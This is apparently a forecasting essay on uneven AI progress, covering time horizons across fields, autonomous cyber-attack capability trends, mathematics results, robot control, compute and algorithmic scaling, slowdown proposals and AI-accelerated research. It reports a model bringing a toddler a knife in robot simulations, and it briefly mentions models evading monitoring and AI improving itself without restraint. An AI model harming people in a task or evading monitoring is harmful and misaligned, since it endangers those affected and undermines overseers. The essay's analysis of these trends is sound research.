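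## Comparing fields: where new kinds of task have arrived and where they have not

If types of task that need the same missing ability become possible together, different fields will advance at different times, and the average pace may not describe any of them. In the second half of 2026, famous open problems in mathematics were solved at a rate of more than one a week, while the best models still could not reliably put a dish into a simulated dishwasher. METR's overall doubling time of 3.6 months is a poor guide to progress on either kind of task.

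### Nine benchmarks compared in July 2025

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) compared nine existing benchmarks using published scores rather than new experiments. METR estimated how long the tasks take people, then worked out which time horizon would produce each model's score.

Many leaderboards give only one overall percentage per model. For these, METR assumed that success falls with task length about as steeply as it does on METR's own suite, where the slope is roughly 0.6. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks take people 10 minutes, the other half take 40, and a model scores 50%. With that slope, a model with a 20-minute horizon should succeed on 65% of the short tasks and 35% of the long ones. The average is 50%, which matches the model's score, so its estimated horizon is 20 minutes. On METR's own suite, estimates made this way were usually within 25% of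 those from the full method.

Fields that consist mainly of reasoning in text advanced together. In science questions, mathematics contests and programming, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. In computer use, where an agent operates websites and desktop programs, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, which put the field about two years behind. On one computer-use benchmark, 75% of failures were attributed to inaccurate mouse clicks.

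Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months. Over five years, that rate multiplies the starting value by eight, while one doubling every four months multiplies it by about 33,000.

In some fields, the time horizon is not a useful measure of a model's ability. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes long and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Video length makes so little difference that the model's "horizon" would be over 1,000 minutes.

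METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, but it warned that the choice of benchmarks could produce that result, because researchers may build benchmarks for fields where they expect progress soon. METR also had very little data on fields with short horizons, so it could not tell whether such fields catch up or stagnate. The comparison mostly left out the main skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

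### Cyber-security

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has applied a similar method to cyber-security. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a self-contained target system. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It reports the horizon at 80% success, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, to keep results comparable over time. As a result, the figures understate what the newest models can do.

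In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, or growing nearly sixfold a year. Leaving out any single model still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the new estimate doesn't depend on one model. However, the earlier estimate came from even fewer models, so some of the difference may be noise in that estimate rather than a change of pace.

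A second estimate supports the same conclusion. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm Lyptus Research tested models against the working times of ten security professionals. It found that these capabilities had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024.

| Field | Period | Doubling time of the horizon |
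|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contest (Mock AIME), METR | to mid-2025 | about 3 months |
| Self-driving (Tesla), METR | to mid-2025 | about 20 months |
| Cyber-security at 80% success, AISI | late 2024 to February 2026 | 4.7 months |
| Cyber-security at 50% success, Lyptus Research | from 2024 | 5.7 months |
| METR's software tasks at 80% success, calculated by AISI | from late 2024 | 4.2 months |

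Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above AISI's trend. AISI could not say how far above, because its suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time.

AISI also has two "cyber ranges", simulated company networks in which a model must carry out a long attack from start to finish. A later version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both. It completed one, a 32-step attack, in six out of ten attempts and the other in three out of ten. A success rate of three in ten would be too low for an employer, but an attacker who can easily try again may need only one success. The networks had no active defenders, so the results don't carry over directly to well-protected companies.

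Signs of the same change also appear outside the tests. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) gives two reasons for caution. For Firefox and Microsoft products, vulnerabilities credited to AI make up only a small share of the increase, and the number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited has grown much less than the number discovered.

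### The burst in mathematics

In 2023 leading models struggled with arithmetic. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* recounts that by 2025 these models nearly matched the world's best high-school contestants. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a decades-old problem in geometry. In November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

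djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, tried to measure the size of this burst. The method ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, then counts how many of the top 100 somebody resolved in each period. In the six months to early December 2026 the count was 32. The earlier record was four in a year, and the total for 1992 to 2025 was below 32. The recent rate is therefore 16 times that of the best earlier year and at least 70 times the average.

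The ranking has the advantage that AI companies did not pick the problems. METR suggests a similar check, which is to count solutions from lists that existed beforehand, such as Hilbert's problems or Ben Green's 100 open problems. But a count of this kind has several weak points:

- Mentions measure how famous a problem is. A famous problem can be easier than an obscure one, or matter less.
- A problem that stays open for longer has more time to collect mentions. If the ranking favours such problems, it will miss some that people solved quickly, and the past will look slower than it was.
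- Companies have aimed their models at famous problems, so the count partly measures where they spent their effort.
- The six months were chosen with the wave already under way, and any peak looks higher if one measures from its foot.
- Somebody has to decide when a problem counts as solved. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on a list of Paul Erdős's questions changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had in fact solved some of them years before.

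Errors in the count would have to be enormous to remove the burst. If a third of the 32 should not have counted, the remaining 21 would still put the rate at about ten times the old record. The count is much less useful for extrapolation, because only 68 of the 100 problems are left. At the present rate they would run out in about 13 months, so the rate has to fall eventually even if models keep improving.

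A fast but steady trend in mathematical ability could have produced the 16-fold rise in solved problems, so the rise doesn't mean that ability itself grew 16-fold. Open problems are ones that the best human mathematicians have failed to solve, so models could improve for years, from arithmetic to contest problems, without solving any. Once models passed the level of the easiest open problems, solutions began to arrive in large numbers. METR had already measured a doubling about every three months on contest problems in 2025.

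OpenAI's October 2026 release gives some idea of how reliable the models are. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model was given about 4,000 open problems and produced results on 372, or 9%. Of those 372, it fully solved 63% (about 6% of all the problems posed) and solved special cases of another 27%. Each result took about as much computing power as three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use.

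Even a success rate of 6% is valuable here, because failed attempts do little harm and a computer can check many of the successes. Of the 372 results, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a program can verify every step.

Lucky finds of counterexamples, single cases that refute a general statement, also don't account for most of the results. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, or 21%. djbinder found about the same share among AI results on the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

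But solving problems is only part of a mathematician's work. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) presents a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in the subject. The signatories accept that AI can solve major problems but object to companies using such problems as a benchmark, because they see solutions as a stand-in for the real aim, understanding. Models have gained the ability to settle stated questions in many areas of mathematics, but the count provides no evidence on whether they can work out which questions are worth asking.

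### Judgment and learning from experience

In METR's November 2026 tests of such judgment, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments and designed no evaluation that METR's staff found useful. But Newsroom America reports that the designs had improved. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

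Both findings can be true, because a design can meet a minimum standard without being something METR would want to use. Qualitative judgments show the direction of change but not its speed, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

Learning from experience is another gap. In July 2026 Epoch AI launched EBR-bench, which tests whether models that repeatedly play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, get better by learning from their mistakes, as a human player would. Epoch AI found little evidence that they do.

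In programming, by contrast, Epoch AI and METR had launched MirrorCode two weeks earlier, a benchmark on which agents work for up to weeks at a time to rebuild existing programs, some tens of thousands of lines long. The best model scored 56%. So models could already do very long tasks while showing little sign of learning from one game to the next. Developers have released stronger models since July, and testing them on EBR-bench would show whether the gap has closed.

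### Robot control

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested general-purpose models on ten household and light industrial tasks, using a simulated robot with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each task, a model had five practice episodes, from which it could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with a different room, lighting and layout.

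| Model | Episodes fully completed, out of 100 | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 | 53.7 |

The 61% average combines tasks with near-perfect success and tasks with almost none. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. But across 90 dishwasher episodes only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model ended an episode with any laundry in the washing machine.

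A growth rate can't be calculated from one test on one date. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from Playground, a company that evaluates robot software, combines results from many robot benchmarks into an index. It measures progress by the odds that the best system outscores π0, the leading robot-control model of October 2024. Those odds doubled about every five months for two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since September 2026.

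The five-week figure deserves little weight as a forecast, because most of the jump came from two models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, released eight days apart. The evidence that AI systems can now do new kinds of task is stronger. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months. Precision tasks showed no measurable progress for a year, so anyone looking only at them in August would have thought the field had stalled. The best system's odds of success on those tasks then rose 21-fold in three months.

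Running real robots this way is still slow and expensive. On the hardest tasks of one real-robot benchmark, the best language model finished one in ten, and each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost about $115.

### Is it a matter of what a computer can check?

The usual explanation for these differences is that reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and a computer can supply millions of scores only for tasks whose results it can check. Mathematics, programming and much of cyber-security qualify, because a computer can check whether a proof is valid, a program passes its tests or an attack gets in. Newsroom America points out that the method is much harder to apply when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to become clear, as in choosing a research direction. The weak results on judgment tasks are consistent with this explanation.

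Robots and board games fit this pattern less well. A simulator can check at once whether a dish is in the rack, and a game has rules and a result, so being checkable is evidently not enough for new abilities to arrive. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, mention that robots lack anything like the internet-scale text from which language models learn. They also tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first described in text and then with a simulated robot to control. The models nearly always behaved well in text, but with the robot they often failed to understand their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations of a scenario designed to provoke failures.

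Developers also have to decide to train for a field, and Playground believes that they have recently begun to do so for robots. Models control these robots by writing code, so models that program better should also control robots better, and among earlier models they mostly did. But GPT-6.2 Astra's robot-control rating is 382 points higher than its programming scores predict, and Fable 5.2's is 190 points higher. Other new models, including Gemini 4 Carbon, are close to the prediction. Playground cannot confirm the cause from public results, but because only two companies' models jumped, this looks more like a deliberate effort than a general rise in ability. That supports a modified version of the explanation, in which a field speeds up when its tasks can be checked and developers train on them.

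The main reply is that slow fields are on the same curve but started lower. METR's comparison supports this for computer use, where horizons were far shorter but grew at a similar rate. On this view, the judgment tasks are where programming was a few years ago, and their move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year is to be expected.

Nearly all of METR's nine benchmarks have answers that are easy to score, so the computer-use results show only that AI can start out weak in a field with checkable answers and still improve as fast there as in other fields. Self-driving, the only real-world field in the comparison, improved much more slowly. These data therefore don't show that judgment will improve at the same rate as programming.

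### What would separate the two explanations

The clearest test is whether the slow field's lag, measured in months, stays constant. Suppose the horizon in a fast field is 16 hours and doubles every four months, while a slow field starts at 15 minutes, six doublings behind.

| Time | Fast field | Slow field, same rate | Slow field, half the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 16 hours | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
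| Year 1 | 128 hours | 2 hours | 42 minutes |
| Year 2 | 1,024 hours | 16 hours | 2 hours |

If the slow field improves at the same rate as the fast one, it stays two years behind, but at half the rate its lag grows from two years to three over the two years shown. The horizons in these two cases differ by a factor of less than three after one year, which is within the uncertainty of many horizon estimates, and by a factor of eight after two. A single year of improvement on METR's judgment tasks therefore cannot show which rate is right. That would require testing at least another year or two of models on the same tasks with the same human judges.

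A quicker test would compare work that can be checked automatically with work that can't, within one subject, so that differences in data and vocabulary don't affect the result. For example, a program could score proofs from successive models while mathematicians rate how interesting the same models' new questions are, without knowing which model wrote them. If both improve from one model to the next, skill trained on checkable work is carrying over. If only the proofs improve, the lack of automatic scoring is a real barrier.

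Robot control offers a third comparison, between developers. If models that nobody trained on robots reach Astra's present level as their general ability rises, then general ability explains most of the gain, and targeted training only made it happen sooner. If those models stay near the old programming trend while specially trained models improve faster, then progress in each field depends on whether companies choose to invest in it. The summer's flat results on precision tasks would then have been a poor guide to the autumn, because they reflected what developers had not yet tried.

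## Asking whether the inputs can keep growing

Developers' budgets limit what they can try. The best models have improved while several inputs grew exponentially: training compute, algorithmic efficiency (the capability obtained from a given amount of compute), data, research staff and money. Anyone who extends a trend line assumes that these inputs will keep growing or that something will replace them, so many forecasters examine the inputs as well as the trend.

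### Why steady gains need multiplying inputs

In pre-training, a model's error falls as a power of the compute that goes into it:

avoidable loss = A × C^(−β)

C is training compute and A is a constant. Measurements by Michaud and colleagues imply a β of about 0.04, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about 9% of the remaining avoidable loss. A developer who added the same amount of compute every year would soon see very little improvement from each addition. Going from one unit to two cuts the avoidable loss by 2.7%, while going from ten to eleven cuts it by 0.4%.

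The extra compute is split between a larger model and more data. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) compares two well-known estimates of the best split. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is compute, while Hoffmann and colleagues found C^0.50 in 2022. With 100 times the compute, the first rule gives a model 29 times as large and 3.5 times the data, while the second gives ten times of each. Pearce and Song attribute much of the disagreement to how the 2020 study counted parameters and to the small models it used.

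Benchmark scores follow a similar pattern. Among models built with the same training recipe, Ho and colleagues expect each tenfold increase in compute to add the same amount of ability, about 0.39 points on a scale where GPT-5 is 1.05 points above GPT-4. Equal yearly gains from compute alone therefore require compute to multiply by the same factor every year.

### A simple growth account

To separate the effects of compute and algorithms, Ho and colleagues first measured how much extra compute helps within three generations of Meta's Llama models. They then attributed the frontier gains that compute couldn't explain to better algorithms. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year.

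For training compute itself, a comment on *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* gives growth of about 12-fold every two years, or 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying the two factors gives 21-fold growth a year in "effective" compute. Since ability rises with the logarithm, the contributions add up:

log₁₀ 3.5 + log₁₀ 6 = 0.54 + 0.78 = 1.32

Compute accounts for 41% of the total and algorithms for 59%. If compute growth halves on this scale, to 1.9-fold a year, the total drops to 1.05 and progress slows by 21%. If compute stops growing, progress slows by 41%. The other figures from Ho and colleagues give a similar split. The frontier rose by 0.55 points a year, and it would have risen by about 0.3 points a year with training compute held fixed.

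The sixfold estimate is very rough, because each Llama generation contributed only four models and the results differ across the three generations. The full range runs from no gain to a fiftyfold gain each year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Share of progress from compute | Slowdown if compute growth halves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% |
| 3-fold | 53% | 27% |
| 6-fold | 41% | 21% |
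| 50-fold | 24% | 12% |

The account also treats the two inputs as independent, although researchers need compute to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Suppose a company's research compute also grows at half the usual rate. After two years, the company has 29% of the research compute it would otherwise have had, and software progress runs at 57% of its usual speed. Combined with the slower growth in training runs, this slows overall progress by 46% instead of 21%. The 46% figure probably overstates the slowdown, because slower progress leaves more easy discoveries to be made, and AI may supply extra research labour.

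Some methods also bring large gains only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a design that is 1.1 times as efficient as the old one at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If runs stopped growing, these improvements would bring smaller gains. Davidson guesses that companies measure algorithmic progress every few months, too short a time for the effect to distort their figures much. Ho and colleagues used a longer record but had too little data to test for the effect.

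Whitfill and colleagues found that compute and METR's time horizon had both grown three- to fourfold a year, which could mean that horizon growth is proportional to compute growth. The table compares that pessimistic reading with the simple account, starting from a horizon of 16 hours that doubles every 4.3 months.

| Yearly compute growth | Horizon after two years, algorithms unaffected | Horizon after two years, growth proportional to compute |
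|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold | 766 hours | 766 hours |
| 1.9-fold | 346 hours | 111 hours |
| None | 156 hours | 16 hours |

Strict proportionality looks too pessimistic. Since 2023 the horizon has grown about sevenfold a year, and there is no sign that training compute sped up to match. But research compute, which outsiders can't see, may have grown faster than the compute in any single training run.

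### What Anthropic's disclosure changes

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates had typically been too high.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. A Claude model that advanced the frontier three years later with under 10²⁶ operations used at most five times as much compute, which means growth of at most 1.7-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold. At that rate, algorithms account for at least 77% of the progress.

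According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the ECI. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Reinforcement learning accounted for most of the difference in scores, though the companies measure loss on different data.

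Forecasts based on the size of training runs had already failed once. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each GPT model before GPT-5 was roughly 100 times larger than its predecessor. GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations of pre-training to continue that pattern. OpenAI broke the pattern after the much larger GPT-4.5 disappointed many people, but the ECI record kept rising at the same rate.

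Because algorithms are becoming more efficient, a slowdown in the growth of training runs would slow progress less than a compute-only forecast implies. Greater efficiency also lets more developers train a model of a given ability. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) calls this bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss capable models (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, that tenfold reduction makes up for only 15 months of algorithmic progress.

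Compute still matters. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company can keep its final training runs small and use far more compute on the experiments that make them efficient.

### Did Mythos Preview's jump come from extra compute?

Claude Mythos Preview gained about six months' worth of progress on Anthropic's index in two months. Todd noticed that it cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it is about five times as large. Given Ho and colleagues' slope, five times the training compute adds 0.27 points, or almost exactly half a year of progress at the usual rate, so extra compute could explain the whole jump.

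If it does, Anthropic used up about 15 months of compute growth, at the usual 3.5-fold a year, on one model. Todd considered this explanation and chance the two most plausible, but allowed that Mythos might instead have learned general skills that would speed up further gains.

Anthropic said that the gains it could identify came from human research, and it kept the details secret. Kaplan's disclosure doesn't settle the matter either. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that it covers only "most" Claude models, so Mythos and Fable could have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

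Later results fit a mixture of causes. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend, as expected if the jump came from a larger model. But a single jump that brought forward four months of progress would fit 16 months of gains into 12, a speed-up of only 1.3 times, well short of METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic's index. Something else must have contributed, and Tadepalli thinks growth in research compute accounts for much of the rest.

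### Gains that come from taking a larger share

The best argument for a coming slowdown is that some inputs grew quickly only because they started small. Reinforcement learning used little of the training budget at first, so developers could multiply it without waiting for more chips. In an invented example, it starts at 1% of training compute and grows 1,000-fold in two years while the total grows 12-fold, which brings it to 83% of the total. After that, it can grow only about as fast as the total does. If the total keeps growing at the same rate, and ability rises with the logarithm of reinforcement learning compute, then reinforcement learning would add to ability at roughly a third of its earlier pace.

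The same thing can happen with the length of training runs. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and on current trends developers will reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. If runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow 2.3-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold, and progress would be 14% slower under the simple account. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once.

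AI developers' shares of the world's chips can't keep rising forever. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic may rapidly increase their shares over the next few years, but continued scaling after that would require an economic transformation. If a developer started with 10% of the world's AI compute, and its compute grew 3.5-fold each year while the world's total doubled, it would have 54% after three years and 94% after four.

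It is much less clear how soon the boost from reinforcement learning will fade. In a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up about twofold just once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. That timing would fit Anthropic adopting large-scale reinforcement learning later. On this reading, Anthropic's recent speed is not a sign of endless acceleration. But the faster rate on the public ECI has already lasted two years, longer than a quick burst would.

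Progress in pre-training has also picked up again. OpenAI published the log-perplexity (pre-training loss) of 13 models, measured on code from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two lines to the data and finds that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, so it is now improving about seven times as fast. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) cites OpenAI's figures as support for the claim in its title.

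Yet ability scores did not speed up nearly as much, according to Radar Digital. Loss on one company's code may be a poor guide to ability. Gains from reinforcement learning may also have begun to shrink, with better pre-training making up the difference. The public data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

### Power, chips, data and money

Epoch AI estimated in an older study that chip production could probably support a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, with a range from 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰. If a developer's largest run uses 10²⁶ operations and grows 3.5-fold a year, it will reach 1.5 × 10²⁸ after four years, which is below that range. A run that starts at 10²⁷ will reach the lower end. Chip production is therefore unlikely to stop the growth of single training runs before 2030, but those runs compete for chips with research and with serving hundreds of millions of users.

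Epoch AI found that a company willing to pay for new power stations could get much more electricity if it planned three to five years ahead. The electricity available for a training run in 2030 therefore depends largely on decisions that companies have already made or will make by 2027.

Data may be a tighter limit for pre-training. Under the second scaling rule, data grows with the square root of compute, so if compute grows 3.5-fold a year, data must grow 1.9-fold a year, or 12-fold over four years. People don't produce new text nearly that fast. Reinforcement learning partly avoids the problem, because models generate their own attempts and need only tasks that can be scored reliably. OpenAI's falling loss suggests that a shortage of text had not stopped pre-training from improving by late 2026.

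Funding has so far kept up with the growth in computing power. The price of computing power has historically fallen about 30% a year, according to Todd, so increasing computing power 3.5-fold a year requires spending about 2.5 times as much each year. Frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, paid for by hundreds of billions of dollars of investment a year.

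There are signs that this growth is under strain. The price of computing power rose 30% in the four months before Todd wrote, when it would normally have fallen. Even if prices stayed flat, spending would have to grow 150-fold over four years instead of 36-fold. Radar Digital has since reported stagnant revenue at OpenAI and a forecast that the company will burn $45 billion in cash. Investors can cover such losses for some time, but only if they believe later models will earn the money back.

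Longer tasks may also become expensive to run. Todd estimates that an agent can do an hour-long programming task for $0.30, compared with $30 for a person. If the cost grows in proportion to the task's length, a 160-hour task costs $48, still a hundredth of what a person would cost. But an agent works from a growing record of its earlier steps. If it had to process the whole record at every step, the cost would grow with the square of the task's length. The 160-hour task would then cost $7,680, compared with $4,800 for a person, and the agent would be more expensive for any task longer than 100 hours. Developers avoid most of this increase by storing earlier calculations and summarising old steps. Still, METR's horizon doesn't measure whether an agent is worth its price, and a model could become able to do month-long projects before many customers would pay for them.

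### Deliberate slowdown

Companies and governments could also choose to slow progress. In September 2026 Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), called for slower gains in capability so that work on the risks could keep up. In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation based on five principles:

- compulsory risk assessments
- outside testing and auditing
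- independent evaluators working inside the companies
- a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without restraint
- measures to pace the frontier as a whole.

The proposals include letting governments block risky training and waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If new generations arrived every six months and all work stopped during the wait, progress would be a quarter to a third slower. The actual slowdown would be smaller, because people and older models would keep working.

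Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, but Anthropic has delayed some of its own training (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Nesov describes the delayed work as a pre-training run put off until January 2027 and guesses that it will produce a model larger than Fable.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes for the AI Futures Project that the essay is a step in the right direction but falls well short. Lifland wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown with China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also doubts that careful engineering and moderate caution will be enough.

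Others would restrict the inputs directly. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting research on new capabilities to 15% of a company's compute, with independent auditors checking how the compute is used. In their example, a company starts at 64%. By the formula Tadepalli uses, cutting that to 15% would slow software progress by almost half. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a runaway acceleration driven by AI research) by a year.

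Limiting only one input gives developers a reason to increase the others. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan warned that capping only pre-training could lead companies to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks. Anthropic would rather base limits on a combination of what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI contributes to building new systems.

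Most published forecasts leave such measures out. No law limited the pace while companies were building the models on the ECI and METR charts, so extending those lines assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. A forecaster has to estimate the chance of a deliberate slowdown separately. Fast progress may raise that chance, since Amodei gave the recent speed of progress as a reason for acting. A one-year delay would be large compared with the other uncertainties here. With the horizon doubling every 4.3 months, it would leave the horizon at about a seventh of its forecast length. Two years of halved compute growth would, on the simple account, leave it at a little under half.

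## Allowing for AI that speeds up AI research

Research labour is the one input to AI progress that AI itself can increasingly supply. As models improve, they do more of the design, coding and testing of their successors, so progress could speed up even if budgets stopped growing. Recent trends already include the effect of AI's help so far, so a forecaster who adds a separate bonus for that help counts part of it twice. The forecast should change only if the help is likely to grow faster or slower than the research gets harder.

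### The loop and the condition for acceleration

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three stages:

1. Better models supply more research labour.
2. More labour increases total research effort, which also depends on compute for experiments.
3. More research effort produces better models.

The feedback loop can weaken at each stage. A model can improve without getting much better at research. Extra labour achieves little if researchers are already waiting for experiments to finish. Extra effort also yields less over time, because people find the easy improvements first.

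Davidson asks whether the loop is strong enough to keep speeding up progress if compute is held fixed. Suppose one generation of models multiplies total research effort by g, and the next takes d times as much effort to build. Each generation takes d/g times as long as the one before, so new generations arrive faster and faster if g is greater than d. If d is greater, each generation takes longer than the last and the loop fades, although progress may still be quicker than without AI.

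Tadepalli uses the formula labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45 for total research effort. If each generation triples research labour while compute stays fixed, total effort grows by a factor of 3^0.55, or about 1.83.

| Generation | Time taken if each needs 1.5 times the effort of the last | Time taken if each needs 2.2 times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 4.9 months | 7.2 months |
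| 3 | 4.0 months | 8.7 months |
| 4 | 3.3 months | 10.4 months |

The pattern in the first column can't continue forever, since it would fit infinitely many generations into 33 months. In the second, a developer could keep every generation at six months by adding 50% more research compute for each new one. A steady pace could therefore occur if AI help and extra compute are just enough to offset the growing difficulty of the research.

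### The bottleneck argument

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. If AI makes half the work instantaneous, the pace only doubles, because the other half takes as long as before. If it makes 80% of the work five times faster, the work as a whole goes 2.8 times faster.

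| Share of work sped up | 5 times faster | 20 times faster | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 95% | 4.2 | 10.3 | 20 |

People usually cite the law as a reason to expect modest effects, as in the first row, but it also implies that the gains grow quickly once AI can do the parts of the work that had limited the overall pace. With AI working 20 times faster, extending it from 50% of the work to 80% adds about 2.3 to the overall speed-up factor, and extending it from 80% to 95% adds about six.

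The law also assumes that researchers need every kind of work in fixed proportions. Thomas Kwa, of METR, compared a range of economic models with data from Anthropic, whose contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and the proportions were fixed, even instantaneous coding could only double the amount of code, because the other work would fill all their time. An eightfold rise therefore means either that researchers can usefully do more coding for each hour of other work, or that much of the new code isn't worth having.

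Kwa's simplest model treats research output as the square root of code multiplied by the square root of other work, so eight times the code makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. This estimate hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work, but it falls somewhat if AI speeds up routine code more than high-stakes code.

The result is much more sensitive to the quality of the code. In an earlier METR trial, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines as without it (a 95% interval). If, as in the middle of that range, Anthropic's developers now write 1.83 times as many lines for the same work, the real increase is 4.4-fold and the uplift is 2.1. If half the remaining code is also of little use, the uplift drops to about 1.5. Kwa's own central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, though others at METR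 dispute it.

Even an uplift of 2.5 for every researcher would speed up the company's software progress only about 1.7 times, by Tadepalli's formula, if research compute is unchanged. Training compute also contributes to progress, and writing code faster doesn't make it grow faster. On the simple growth account, where algorithms supply 59% of progress, the company's models would improve about 1.4 times as fast as before.

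### METR's assessment of Anthropic

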